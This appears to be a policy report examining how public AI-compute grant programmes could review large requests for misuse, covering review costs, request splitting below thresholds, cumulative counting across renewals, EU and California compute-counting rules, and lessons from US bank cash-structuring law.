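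If g is at least a, the formula no longer holds because the total depends almost entirely on the very largest grants. Reviewing a handful of projects would then cover nearly all the risk. This might describe a programme in which the only concern is a new general-purpose model more capable than any other.

No single value of g is likely to suit a whole programme. The evidence suggests that g may be high for training new general-purpose models and close to zero for biological tools or for adapting a downloaded model. If half the risk came from work with g = 1 and half from work with g = 0, reviewing the largest 5% of grants would cover about 36% of the total risk.

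The formula also leaves out how many people can use a grant. Science gateways are websites that run standard research programs on a shared allocation. White and colleagues counted 35,185 people who ran jobs through gateways on ACCESS, three times the number who submitted jobs directly, but the gateway jobs used only 3% of the computing. If risk depends more on the number of users than on the hours used, gateways deserve more attention than their share of computing suggests. But most gateways offer a narrow set of programs, which limits what their users can do.

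### What review costs

Full review takes a lot of expert time. Canada's 2025 competition used more than 100 volunteers to review 702 applications. If two people read each application, each reviewer would have up to 14 to assess. Canada saves some of this time by giving only a technical review to fast-track applications and to research platforms that already have a multi-year award.

Under XSEDE, about 31% of allocations were of types that required a full proposal and a committee decision, and these received roughly 90% of the time awarded. ACCESS has since moved many mid-sized requests to lighter review. In one round, it received 91 Maximize proposals from 58 principal investigators (ACCESS, 2024). At that rate, it would receive around 180 a year.

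The ACCESS panel seems to turn down very few proposals. The 90 awards appear to come from the same round as the 91 proposals, and the average project received 90% of what it requested, so the panel mostly adjusts amounts. A misuse review would need the power to refuse a project or set conditions, and members willing to use it.

Delay is the drawback that applicants notice most. ACCESS set deadlines of 31 January and 31 July 2025 for the following Maximize rounds, with awards starting in April and October. A team waits at least two months for computing time, and about eight if it has just missed a deadline. If needs arise evenly over the year, the average wait is about five months.

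INCITE takes about as long. Proposals for its 2026 awards were due on 16 June (Executive Gov, 2025), and it announced the awards on 17 November (INCITE, 2025). Peer and technical review lasts four months, according to the OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge computing centre that runs Frontier. The committee chose 75 of 143 proposals, so nearly half of the teams waited five months and were turned down.

Long waits harm small projects more than large ones. *Longitudinal user and usage patterns in the XSEDE user community* found that small users were more often working on short-lived projects, while the biggest users tended somewhat to stay big. A student with one summer for a project can't wait until October. A large team can usually plan ahead, and reviewers may already know its work, since 13 of the 54 INCITE awards are renewals.

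### An example with 1,000 requests

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 requests a year, slightly fewer than ACCESS received in its first year. The review costs here are assumptions, because programmes tend to publish deadlines and numbers of reviewers rather than hours worked. A full misuse review takes 15 hours, six from each of two specialists and three from staff. A short check takes one trained staff member half an hour. Each hour costs $100.

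Suppose also that a full review catches half of the risk it examines, and a short check catches a fifth. With the same Pareto distribution as before, the results are:

| Policy | Hours a year | Cost | Risk caught, g = 1 | Risk caught, g = 0.5 | Risk caught, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of the largest 50 | 750 | $75,000 | 33% | 9% | 3% |
| Full review of the largest 100 | 1,500 | $150,000 | 36% | 13% | 5% |
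| Short check of all 1,000 | 500 | $50,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Full review of the largest 50, short check of the rest | 1,225 | $122,500 | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| Full review of all 1,000 | 15,000 | $1.5 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When risk is proportional to size, reviewing the largest 50 requests catches two-thirds as much risk as reviewing every request, at a twentieth of the cost. Doubling the number of reviews adds only three percentage points. When g is 0.5, a short check of every request catches more than twice as much risk as a full review of the largest 50, and costs less. The two policies catch equal amounts of risk when g is about 0.8.

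This comparison depends heavily on how well a short check works. If the check catches only 5% of the risk, which is possible when staff see only an abstract, it does better than the large-grant review only if g is below about 0.3. Short checks also produce false alarms. If staff wrongly flagged 2% of requests and sent each one for full review, the 20 extra reviews would take 300 hours and cost $30,000.

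A national programme could easily afford any of the cheaper policies. The new NAIRR operations center will receive an average of $7 million a year. A full review of the largest 50 requests would cost about 1% of that, and adding the short check would keep the total below 2%. A full review of every request would cost more than 20%.

The delays differ even more than the costs. Reviewers could assess the largest requests for misuse while judging their merit, with little or no extra wait. With enough trained staff, half-hour checks could fit into the day or so that ACCESS usually takes to decide on small requests. But if the other 950 applicants each had to wait two months for a panel, their waits would add up to about 156 years.

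A programme that reviews only its largest grants will never learn g, because it won't know what the small ones contain. Random checks on small grants would help, but past projects could provide a first estimate sooner. Towns and Hart (2020) published a dataset covering fifteen years of American allocations, with each project's title, abstract, and the amount of computing it received and used. Specialists could rate a sample of these projects for potential misuse, without knowing their size, and then check whether the larger ones scored higher. The estimate would be rough, because abstracts leave out a lot and few of the older projects involved modern AI, but it would still be better than choosing a cutoff by assuming that risk rises in proportion to GPU-hours.

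## How can one body of work be divided among several requests?

One piece of work often arrives as several requests, but a programme that reviews only its largest allocations assumes it arrives as one. A professor may run three projects under three research grants, or several members of a team may each apply. Splitting means dividing one body of work into several requests, for any reason. Structuring means splitting work to stay below a threshold that would trigger a report or a review. An application form rarely shows why work was split, and most programmes seem to have written their rules on multiple requests with fairness and workload in mind.

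### One investigator, several projects

Investigators with several projects usually have several grants. Each grant pays for its own staff and requires its own results, so it makes sense to keep the computing separate too. ACCESS normally allows one project per merit-reviewed grant, though investigators may combine similar work from several grants. An investigator without funding must fit all their work into one project.

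Exceptions allow an investigator to run a science gateway as a separate project and to request any number of projects for courses and training, which keeps students' accounts apart from research. The ACCESS review panel can also advise an investigator to divide a proposal into separate requests.

The grant requirement is an obstacle to structuring, even if ACCESS didn't intend it as one, because hardly anyone would spend months winning a second research grant to avoid writing a ten-page proposal. The teaching exception is looser because it has no numerical limit, but a teaching project lasts only about as long as the course.

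Britain's Gateway route doesn't limit how many applications one researcher can submit, provided that each is "standalone". UKRI doesn't define the word on its Gateway page, but a natural reading is that each project must be able to produce its result even if UKRI turns the others down. Under that reading, two tests of unrelated algorithms would qualify, but seven pieces of one training run would not. To enforce this, the staff member reviewing one of the seven applications would have to notice the other six.

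The larger Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, was stricter. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* allowed a person to be project lead on only one application. UKRI guidance from November 2025 had no such limit. UKRI seems to have added it in December along with distributed peer review, in which applicants assess about five of each other's proposals, so it may have wanted to keep the new review system manageable rather than to prevent applicants from splitting their work.

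Canada's annual competition has a similar rule. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* lets a principal investigator lead only one research-group application at a time, but they can join other groups' applications as a co-investigator or collaborator. The rule therefore doesn't limit how much computing one person can use.

EuroHPC JU (2025) addresses simultaneous proposals in its call for Benchmark access, which provides small amounts of time for testing code. If an applicant submits several good proposals for the same monthly deadline, the extra ones rank behind other applicants' proposals and receive time only if some is left over. The call pages for EuroHPC JU's Playground and Fast Lane modes state no limit on the number of applications. Its FAQ about the AI machines doesn't mention the issue either, and refers applicants to the terms of reference and access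 policy.

Projects under one investigator are the easiest to connect, because the same name appears on every form.

### Colleagues and related companies

Members of one team often have their own grants, students and deadlines. ACCESS tells close collaborators, such as researchers on a linked set of NSF awards, to submit one request with one of them as principal investigator. But the leader of an ACCESS project need not lead the grant that supports it, so staff looking for related requests should compare grant numbers as well as names.

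Canada has had to deal with the reverse problem. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Resource Allocation Competition application guide* rejects "departmental" applications, in which investigators pool their needs without sharing a research project. Any rule for adding requests together must also avoid combining unrelated work, because two chemists in the same building may be working on entirely separate projects.

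A reviewer who received two requests from one team would see different principal investigators, but perhaps similar abstracts and some of the same users. Under distributed peer review, the two requests could easily go to different assessors, since each reads only about five applications. The British forms also list team members in a section that assessors do not score. UKRI staff, who check every application for eligibility, have a better chance of noticing the connection.

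Related legal entities are harder to spot. A university and its spin-off company, or a parent company and its subsidiary, may work on the same model but have separate staff and accounts, so their applications would show different employers and email domains. The British routes set no limit even on applications from a single organisation. However, the Innovator route required businesses to have a number at Companies House, Britain's public company register, which names directors and major owners. Staff could use the register to check whether two applicants are under common control, although the guidance does not describe such a check.

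Sometimes a programme's categories divide a team. EuroHPC JU's AI for Science mode accepts scientists, as well as companies that take part in EU-funded research. All other companies must use its industrial modes. A university and a start-up that work together without EU funding may therefore have to apply separately.

According to *EuroHPC access*, a guide from IZUM, the Slovenian institute that runs the Vega supercomputer, EuroHPC JU may disqualify later proposals from any member of a research group if the principal investigator fails to submit a final report. EuroHPC JU could also use group membership to decide which simultaneous requests belong together.

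### Several programmes

A team may apply to a second programme because that programme's machine suits the work better, or because the first programme might reject its request. Reviewers see only the requests made to their own programme, unless they ask about others. The ACCESS allocations policy requires applicants to explain which grants support the work, but it has no general requirement to list computing time from other programmes.

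A proposal template from Discoverer asks applicants for Regular access to name the earlier EuroHPC or national projects they used to prepare the proposal. This is meant to show that their software runs well, so the answer would cover past tests and might leave out a large grant the team holds now. In Britain, applicants covered by subsidy law must give their subsidy history. That history ought to reveal some free computing from other public bodies, but the requirement would miss most academic teams.

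Under UKRI's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, small and medium-sized firms could apply either to that call or to the separate Sovereign AI compute offer, but UKRI would not consider them through both. This rule is much easier to enforce than one covering programmes in different countries, because both routes belong to the British government.

| Programme or route | Requests one investigator can lead | Rule for teams and organisations |
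|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | One per merit-reviewed grant, or one if unfunded; extra for gateways and teaching | Close collaborators should file together |
| UK Gateway | No limit if each stands alone | No limit per organisation |
| UK Innovator (closed) | One | No limit per organisation |
| UK open access call, 2026 (closed) | No limit stated | No limit per organisation; small and medium-sized firms could not also use the Sovereign AI offer |
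| EuroHPC Benchmark | Several, but extra ones wait behind other applicants' | — |
| EuroHPC Playground and Fast Lane | No limit stated on the call pages | — |
| Canada, research groups | One at a time | No pooled requests from unconnected investigators |

Applicants to the NAIRR pilot's research route have less reason to split a request, because the pilot sets no upper limit on request size and sends proposals of every size to peer reviewers.

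### Three Discover projects

Suppose an investigator with three research grants requests a Discover project for each. At 1.5 million credits apiece, the projects total 4.5 million, which exceeds the 3 million ceiling of Accelerate, the tier where committee members begin to judge proposals. Combining the work in one project would require a Maximize allocation, with a ten-page proposal and review by a full panel. The three separate requests need only a one-page description each and staff checks, which ACCESS typically completes within two weeks. ACCESS lets the investigator choose either approach.

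Under the Illinois conversion, the three projects would provide about 34,000 to 67,500 hours on H100-class chips. At 40% utilisation, that is 4.8 × 10²² to 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. The higher estimate almost reaches the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

ACCESS would release 2.25 million of the credits at first and the rest after a progress report from each project. Staff would see the same name on all three requests, but the requests might be for quite different pieces of research, each of which a funder had already reviewed. In that case the total would be a weak indicator of risk, since no single piece of work exceeds the Discover limit.

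### Seven Gateway awards

Seven Gateway awards of 10,000 GPU-hours each total 70,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 10²³ FLOP on Isambard-AI. A single request of that size would have fitted the 2026 open access call, where other applicants would have assessed it on criteria that included previous use of GPUs and how the team would manage ethical considerations. The ethics criterion is the closest thing to a misuse review in these British routes, and the Gateway criteria do not include one. Seven separate awards could therefore provide the same total without any assessor scoring an answer about ethics.

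Winning all seven at once would be difficult. UKRI has limited computing time to give out each fortnight, chooses partly at random, and favours people who haven't used the machines before. If each application had an independent 50% chance, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. Even at 80% each, all seven would succeed only about a fifth of the time.

A team may also file several small requests simply because no route offers the amount it needs. Gateway offers 10,000 hours and Rapid Access up to 20,000, while the Innovator route and the open access call both started at 50,000. A team that needed 30,000 hours would have had to ask for too much or divide its work. Both of the larger routes are now closed, so a university group that needs 70,000 hours may have to wait for another call. UKRI might reduce split requests more by filling the gap above 20,000 hours than by adopting a stricter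 rule.

### How useful is divided time?

A team training one large model gets less use from several grants than from a single grant of the same total size. A job normally draws on one project's allocation, and ACCESS does not let investigators move credits between projects. A team therefore can't combine credits from three Discover projects to run one large job.

Time on separate machines is even harder to combine. The GPUs in a training run exchange data constantly, and connections inside a supercomputer are far faster than those between cities. The machines may also need different software. In October 2026, UKRI replaced Dawn in the Gateway route with Zenith, a Cambridge machine built with AMD. A team with time on both Zenith and Isambard-AI would probably have to adapt code written for Nvidia chips. Some researchers train across several sites, and the NAIRR pilot accepts this as a reason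 to request more than one machine but otherwise recommends choosing one.

Expiry dates add to the difficulty. A Gateway project must use its hours within three months and can't postpone its start once UKRI has made the award. 10,000 GPU-hours spread evenly over that period would keep fewer than five GPUs busy. A team could use more GPUs for a shorter time, but each job would have to wait in the shared queue, and many centres limit the size or length of jobs. The open access call also imposed usage quotas over the life of each project.

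Computing time divided among several requests can still be useful. An interrupted training run can resume from its last save, and some projects divide easily, such as running a finished model on many separate questions or training a series of small biological models. The practical obstacles to dividing work are greatest for a large new general-purpose model, which is also the kind of work a size threshold catches best. They hinder hazardous work much less when it needs little computation.

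### Looking for requests just below a limit

A programme can test for structuring by counting how many requests fall just below a threshold. If applicants ignored the threshold, the number of requests would change fairly smoothly with size. Unusually many requests just below the threshold and unusually few just above it would suggest that some applicants are adjusting their requests to avoid the next tier. Economists use the same method on tax returns and call the pattern bunching.

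EuroHPC's Fast Lane would suit this test because companies can request any amount from 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours (Czech National Competence Centre in HPC, *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, 2025). Suppose a steady trend in the number of smaller requests predicts 26 requests between 45,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 70 arrive. Chance would usually move the count by about five in either direction, so it would be very unlikely to explain an excess of 44.

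The number of requests above the limit can help explain the excess below it. If 44 teams had asked for less than they wanted, about 44 requests should be missing from the next tier. If only 20 are missing, there are about two extra requests below the limit for each missing one, as splitting would produce. But quick approval may also have attracted companies that would not otherwise have applied, so staff would need to read the requests to see whether any belonged together.

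Requests can also cluster at round numbers. Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent NAIRR request was for exactly 50,000 GPU-hours, although NAIRR has no threshold there. A cluster below an ACCESS limit might only mean that researchers followed ACCESS's advice to fit their work within a tier. A change in the threshold would give better evidence of its effect. When Canada raised the minimum for its competition in 2024, any cluster caused by the old limit should have moved up to the new one, while a cluster caused by round numbers should have stayed where it was.

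The test works badly where applicants can't choose an exact amount. Nearly all Gateway awards are likely to be for 10,000 hours, and ACCESS ties its credits to each tier's limit. In these cases, it would be better to group requests by investigator, grant and team, and count the groups whose combined requests exceed a limit that each request stays under. Outsiders could attempt a rough version with ACCESS's public list of approved projects, and NAIRR Pilot (2025) promises a similar list that includes the resources allocated. Public lists would still omit refused requests and many of each team's members.

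Nobody appears to have published either kind of test for public computing requests or documented a case of structuring in public AI computing. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that structuring doesn't happen, because programmes have had little reason to look for it. Applicants have also had little reason to use it to avoid scrutiny, since reviewers at the larger tiers mostly examine scientific merit and efficiency. Any structuring today is probably an attempt to save paperwork or avoid a six-month wait.

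A misuse review would give some applicants a new reason to stay below the size threshold that triggers it. The San Diego center could record the sizes of NAIRR requests and the links between them for a year before attaching such a review to any tier. If requests then clustered below the threshold, staff would know that the cluster was new.

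## How is computing time counted when a grant is renewed, topped up or extended?

One body of work can also lead to several requests over several years, as a project runs out of hours or time and asks for more. In the three lower ACCESS tiers, the running total carries over with each request, except for a renewal under a new research grant, which restores the full limit. Other programmes mostly start a new count with each award. A series of modest awards can therefore exceed a limit in total even if each award is below it.

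### Continuing an ACCESS project

ACCESS releases credits in two halves. An Explore project, which has a limit of 400,000 credits, starts with up to 200,000. To get the rest, the investigator requests a supplement and attaches a report of up to three pages on progress so far and the plan for finishing the work. The supplement does not raise the limit, and the credits already released still count toward it.

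An extension adds time but no credits. Investigators can request one only in the last 90 days of a project, according to ACCESS's *How-To*. If the funder extends the research grant, the computing project can be extended to match, with up to six more months to finish. The site that runs the machine may take back part of a large unused balance when it approves the extension.

When a project upgrades to a larger tier, it first receives half of the new tier's limit, minus the credits it has already spent. An investigator who has spent all 400,000 Explore credits and moves to Discover therefore receives 750,000 minus 400,000, or 350,000. After a progress report, the project receives another 750,000, which brings its total, including the Explore credits, to the Discover limit of 1.5 million.

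Under the same formula, a project that has spent all 1.5 million of its Discover credits and moves up to Accelerate would receive nothing at first, because those credits are subtracted from the 1.5 million in the first half of the Accelerate award. Presumably staff release some of the second half early, since the upgrade proposal already has to describe the team's progress.

A renewal starts the count again. When a project's research grant ends and the investigator has another, ACCESS allows the project to continue with the full credit limit. Unused credits expire, and used ones no longer count toward the limit. The total credits available to a team therefore depend partly on how funders divide their money. A team with one five-year grant gets a single Discover limit for the whole period, while a team with a three-year grant followed by a two-year one gets two. Investigators without a grant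 can extend a project a year at a time for up to five years, but must stay within one limit throughout.

Maximize projects usually get one-year awards. Their supplements have no fixed limit, though ACCESS may defer a request to the next panel when machines are busy. Each annual renewal is a new award, and the cumulative total has no cap. Before deciding on a renewal, the panel reads a progress report on the previous year.

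### A five-year ledger

Suppose an investigator has a three-year research grant followed by a two-year one, and uses every credit before asking for more. The table shows the total credits, counted in three ways.

| Year | Step | Credits released | Current project | Last three years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explore, both halves | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | Upgrade to Discover, first release | 350,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
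| 3 | Discover, second half | 750,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 4 | Renewal under the new grant, first half | 750,000 | 750,000 | 1,850,000 | 2,250,000 |
| 5 | Renewal, second half | 750,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,250,000 | 3,000,000 |

The project never exceeds the Discover limit of 1.5 million credits, so committee members never judge its merit, even though the investigator's five-year total is twice that limit. If the same work had run under one five-year grant, the investigator would have needed an Accelerate project and a committee review to get that many credits.

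The total is still modest, since even 3 million credits provide less training compute than the EU's lower threshold. The second grant may also have supported unrelated research. The ledger shows that the tier limit doesn't cap how much one person receives, which matters more in programmes with larger awards.

### Top-ups, trial periods and yearly renewals elsewhere

UKRI allows each Gateway project a single top-up of 50%, from 10,000 GPU-hours to 15,000. The team must have used over 90% of its original award and have enough of its three months left to use the extra hours. UKRI also checks compliance with the subsidy rules again, but it doesn't mention a second review of the project itself. If a standalone application follows later, its hours are counted from zero.

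The Innovator route, now closed, began with a one-month trial for teams that had not already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. UKRI held back the full award until they had shown that their plans were feasible and scalable, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours, which would keep about 14 GPUs busy for a month. UKRI counted the trial hours as part of the award.

This trial rewards teams for using a lot of computing quickly, but a programme could use the same pause to check for misuse. By the halfway point, a team may have an early version of its model to test, and the programme still controls the remaining hours.

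INCITE can approve a project for up to three years but sets its computing time one year at a time. Its *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* calls for a report of up to 14 pages on achievements and plans, including the share of node-hours used on each machine and any change in the project's scope. Experts use this report to set the next year's allocation. INCITE doesn't extend projects beyond their approved term, so a team that wants to continue after that must submit a new proposal.

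Over three years, these awards can add up to more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's upper threshold. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 node-hours on Aurora, the bottom of INCITE's usual range, provide about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two renewals of the same size would bring the total to just over 10²⁵ FLOP. A model would reach the threshold only if nearly all of that compute went into it.

The Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS, limits how fast a project can grow. Projects can last up to 36 months, and at each renewal they can request at most 20% more than their original grant. A project that got the maximum each time would receive 3.4 times its original grant over three years. CSCS suspends projects that don't submit their renewal report.

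NAIRR pilot projects last 12 months, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne computing centre. A team that needs longer submits a support ticket. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center says in *Allocations* that approval may depend on the project's scope and the resources available.

Extending an award of a fixed number of hours adds no computing, but some NAIRR awards reserve part of a machine for a set period, and extending those does. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes an Nvidia contribution of at least four DGX servers for at least a month. With eight GPUs each, four servers provide about 23,000 GPU-hours in a month, and a second month would double that. The programme should record an extension of this kind of award as a top-up too.

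| Programme | Step | What it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, lower tiers | Supplement after a progress report | Second half of the limit | Carries over |
| ACCESS, lower tiers | Extension | Time | Carries over |
| ACCESS, lower tiers | Upgrade | Credits up to the new limit | Carries over |
| ACCESS, lower tiers | Renewal under a new grant | A full new limit | Starts again |
| ACCESS Maximize | Yearly renewal | A new award | Starts again |
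| UK Gateway | Top-up | 5,000 GPU-hours | Carries over, but starts again with a new application |
| UK Innovator (closed) | Trial month | Nothing; releases the rest of the award | Carries over |
| INCITE | Yearly renewal | A new yearly award | Starts again, though reviewers see the past year's use |
| CSCS | Yearly renewal | Up to 120% of the original grant | Starts again |
| NAIRR pilot | Extension | Time, and computing if the award is a reserved machine | — |

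### Counting by project or by person

Counting by project is easiest because the accounting system already charges every job to a project. It also suits rationing, since applicants have to justify each project's hours separately. Its main weakness for a misuse review is that the count returns to zero with each renewal or new application.

A programme could instead add up everything an investigator has received over a rolling period. In the ledger above, no single year's total exceeds 750,000 credits, but a three-year total would pass 1.5 million in the fourth year, soon after the renewal. A longer period would catch more series of requests, but it would also flag more people only because they had been doing research for a long time.

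The total should count hours used rather than hours awarded, because many small awards go partly or wholly unused. ACCESS's upgrade rule already works this way. The programme would also need to adjust for chip type, since a five-year record could easily span several generations of hardware.

Adding up hours by project leader would flag the heads of large laboratories first, because they lead projects for many students. Counting by user would assign the hours to those students instead, and ACCESS already shows project leaders how much each user consumes. But one student's jobs may be part of a model that the whole group is building. With either method, a reviewer couldn't tell from the totals whether the hours went into one large model or 50 small ones.

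### Counting by model

Laws on powerful AI count computation by model, so they need rules on where a model begins and which computation belongs to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules. Under them, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Anything the same developer does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model and adds to its total.

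For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts nearly everything that contributes to the model's abilities, including generating private synthetic data. If a team generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100.

Some of what a team does with a grant doesn't count toward the model, and some computation that counts never appears in the grant.

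| Activity | Uses the team's grant? | Counts toward the EU's 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Yes | No |
| Experiments that fail and leave nothing in the model | Yes | No |
| Training a larger model to distil into this one | Yes | No |
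| Another company generating private training text for the team | No | Yes |
| Original training of a downloaded model | No | Yes |

Suppose a team spends a 50,000-hour grant on a main training run (30,000 hours), private synthetic data (5,000), testing (5,000) and failed experiments (10,000). The grant ledger records all 50,000 hours, the broad count includes 35,000, and the narrow count includes 30,000.

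A different rule applies when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 23,000 H100-class hours, less than half the Fast Lane limit. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed the one-third cutoff in 2025 but thought the number might grow.

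The Commission has since issued new guidance on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A grant programme that borrowed these counting rules would need to keep its own version up to date.

California's SB 53 has a shorter rule, which counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU guidelines, the Act doesn't specify how to treat synthetic data or failed experiments. Its duties apply to developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so a university that fine-tuned another developer's model probably wouldn't have to count that developer's computing as its own.

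The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends in *Measuring Training Compute* that counts of training compute exclude discarded versions of a model and recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing the result. The European Commission also excludes recomputation. Discarded versions and recomputation both use GPU-hours, so a grant ledger would still include them.

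In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for making such rules hard to game, not discouraging developers from reducing risks, and keeping the rules consistent across companies and countries. By these aims, the EU's decision to leave out safety tests seems right, because a developer close to a threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. Its decision to leave out the larger model used in distillation is harder to defend, since the smaller model can gain much of its ability from computation that isn't counted in its total.

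### Which grants fed which model?

Suppose a team uses 50,000 H100-class hours under one grant and 30,000 under the next. If the team uses the second grant to continue training the first model, its total training compute could reach 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, above the EU's lower threshold. If the team instead trains a separate model under each grant, neither model reaches the threshold. The programme's ledger would show the same users, machines, dates and hours in both cases.

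A partly trained model is a set of files, so a team can save it at the end of one project and load it at the start of another, even on a different machine. The accounting system can't distinguish a job that continues training an old model from any other job that reserves the same number of GPUs. Similar abstracts may suggest that two projects are training the same model, but one group may train several unrelated models, and two groups with quite different abstracts may work on the same one.

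A programme could ask each team whether it started from an existing model and, if so, which version, who trained it, and how much computation had already gone into it. A team that trained from scratch could simply answer no. Each team would also name the model it produced, so that staff could match it with the starting point of a later project.

Programmes could ask this question in documents they already require. ACCESS could add it to the progress report and to the final report it requires when a project ends. INCITE requires a table that lists the node-hours, software used and tasks completed for each milestone. Adding a column for the model created or changed in each milestone would make the table a rough record of computation per model.

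The answers would be hard to verify. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to check both the training runs that developers declare and those they don't. A grant programme can at least compare a team's answer with the GPU-hours it used. If a team used 70,000 H100-class hours and reported only 10²² FLOP of training, about a tenth of what those hours could provide, staff could ask what the remaining hours were for.

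Teams could also submit a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes, for each of their starting and finished model files. A match would show that one project had begun with exactly the file that another produced. But even a little unreported training in between would change the code, so the lack of a match wouldn't prove that the projects were separate.

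## What do bank reporting and other quantity limits teach about split requests?

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and some customers split their cash to stay below the reporting limit. The government responded with a rule that adds related transactions together and a law that makes deliberate splitting a crime. Public compute programmes could adapt the rule fairly easily. The law is a worse model because it depends on proving why someone split a transaction, and for years the government used it to seize money from honest business owners. Limits on toxins, radioactive material and public purchases handle splitting in other ways, and some of these would suit an allocation office better.

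### How the cash rules work

A bank, casino or money services business (such as a cheque casher) must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The report includes the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who handled the cash. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system. A report is not an accusation of wrongdoing, and many are about grocery stores, restaurants and petrol stations.

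Since 1987, banks have also had to treat several cash transactions as one if they know the transactions are by or for the same person, even if they took place at different branches or cash machines. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report for $11,000. The Treasury introduced this rule to deal with structuring, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

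The aggregation rule covers only one business day, but banks must also watch for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions that total at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect the customer designed them to avoid a cash report. The report includes a written account of what looked wrong, so it takes more judgement than a cash report.

Finally, structuring is a crime in itself. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who causes or tries to cause a bank not to file a report in order to evade the reporting requirement. FinCEN (2025) explains that structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The total at any single bank need not exceed $10,000 in a day. According to FindLaw's text of the section,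 the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another law or took part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The Supreme Court considered the meaning of intent in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. After the casino said it would have to report the payment, he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several banks. A jury convicted him of structuring.

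The Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The law then punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority decided that this required knowing that structuring was illegal. Ratzlaf knew about the reports and wanted to avoid one, but that was not enough. The majority noted that people may have innocent reasons for avoiding a report, such as keeping a former spouse from finding out how much money they have.

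Congress removed the "willfully" requirement for structuring later that year. Prosecutors now have to show that a person knew about the reporting requirement and split the cash to avoid it. They don't have to show that the person knew splitting it was a crime or that the money came from crime.

An allocation office would find even this lower standard hard to apply. Prosecutors can question witnesses and obtain bank records, while a programme officer has only a few application forms. The officer also has less need to know why an applicant split a request. If three requests supply computing time for one training run, a misuse review should cover the whole run, whether the team divided it to avoid the review or because the money came from three grants. The reason would matter only if the programme wanted to punish someone. Even then, it would be easier to ask applicants to list their related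 requests and act against those who gave false answers.

### Has the limit changed?

The $10,000 limit dates from 1972, and by September 2026 neither Congress nor the Treasury had changed it. In January 2026, a House committee voted 30–24 for a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The bill, *H.R. 1799* (2026), was on the House calendar by March. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers that the Treasury's leaders were discussing the limits (MLex). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise them and also consider how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

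In October 2025, FinCEN and four bank regulators changed their guidance on structuring, telling banks that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A structuring report is required only if the bank also knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report. The regulators presented this as a clarification of existing law. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that Treasury under secretary John Hurley had described the time and money spent reporting legitimate businesses for structuring as inefficient and unnecessary.

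The government has set a much lower limit in some places. Certain money services businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. A March 2025 order set the lower figure at $200, but FinCEN raised it that September, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). The latest order covers selected postcodes in eight counties and expires on 1 March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). A compute programme could likewise set a lower review threshold for one sensitive field, such as biological models, without changing the threshold for other applicants. If the lower threshold had an expiry date, the programme would have to decide whether it had been worth the trouble.

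### Twenty million reports a year

Financial institutions filed 20.9 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 12.9 million in 2002. Inflation is probably part of the reason, since $10,000 in 1972 was worth about as much as $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that a limit adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Doubling the limit to $20,000 would have cut it by 65% in 2023. An earlier GAO review cited the same 65% reduction for 2018, and found that doubling the limit for suspicious activity reports would have cut those reports by only 21%.

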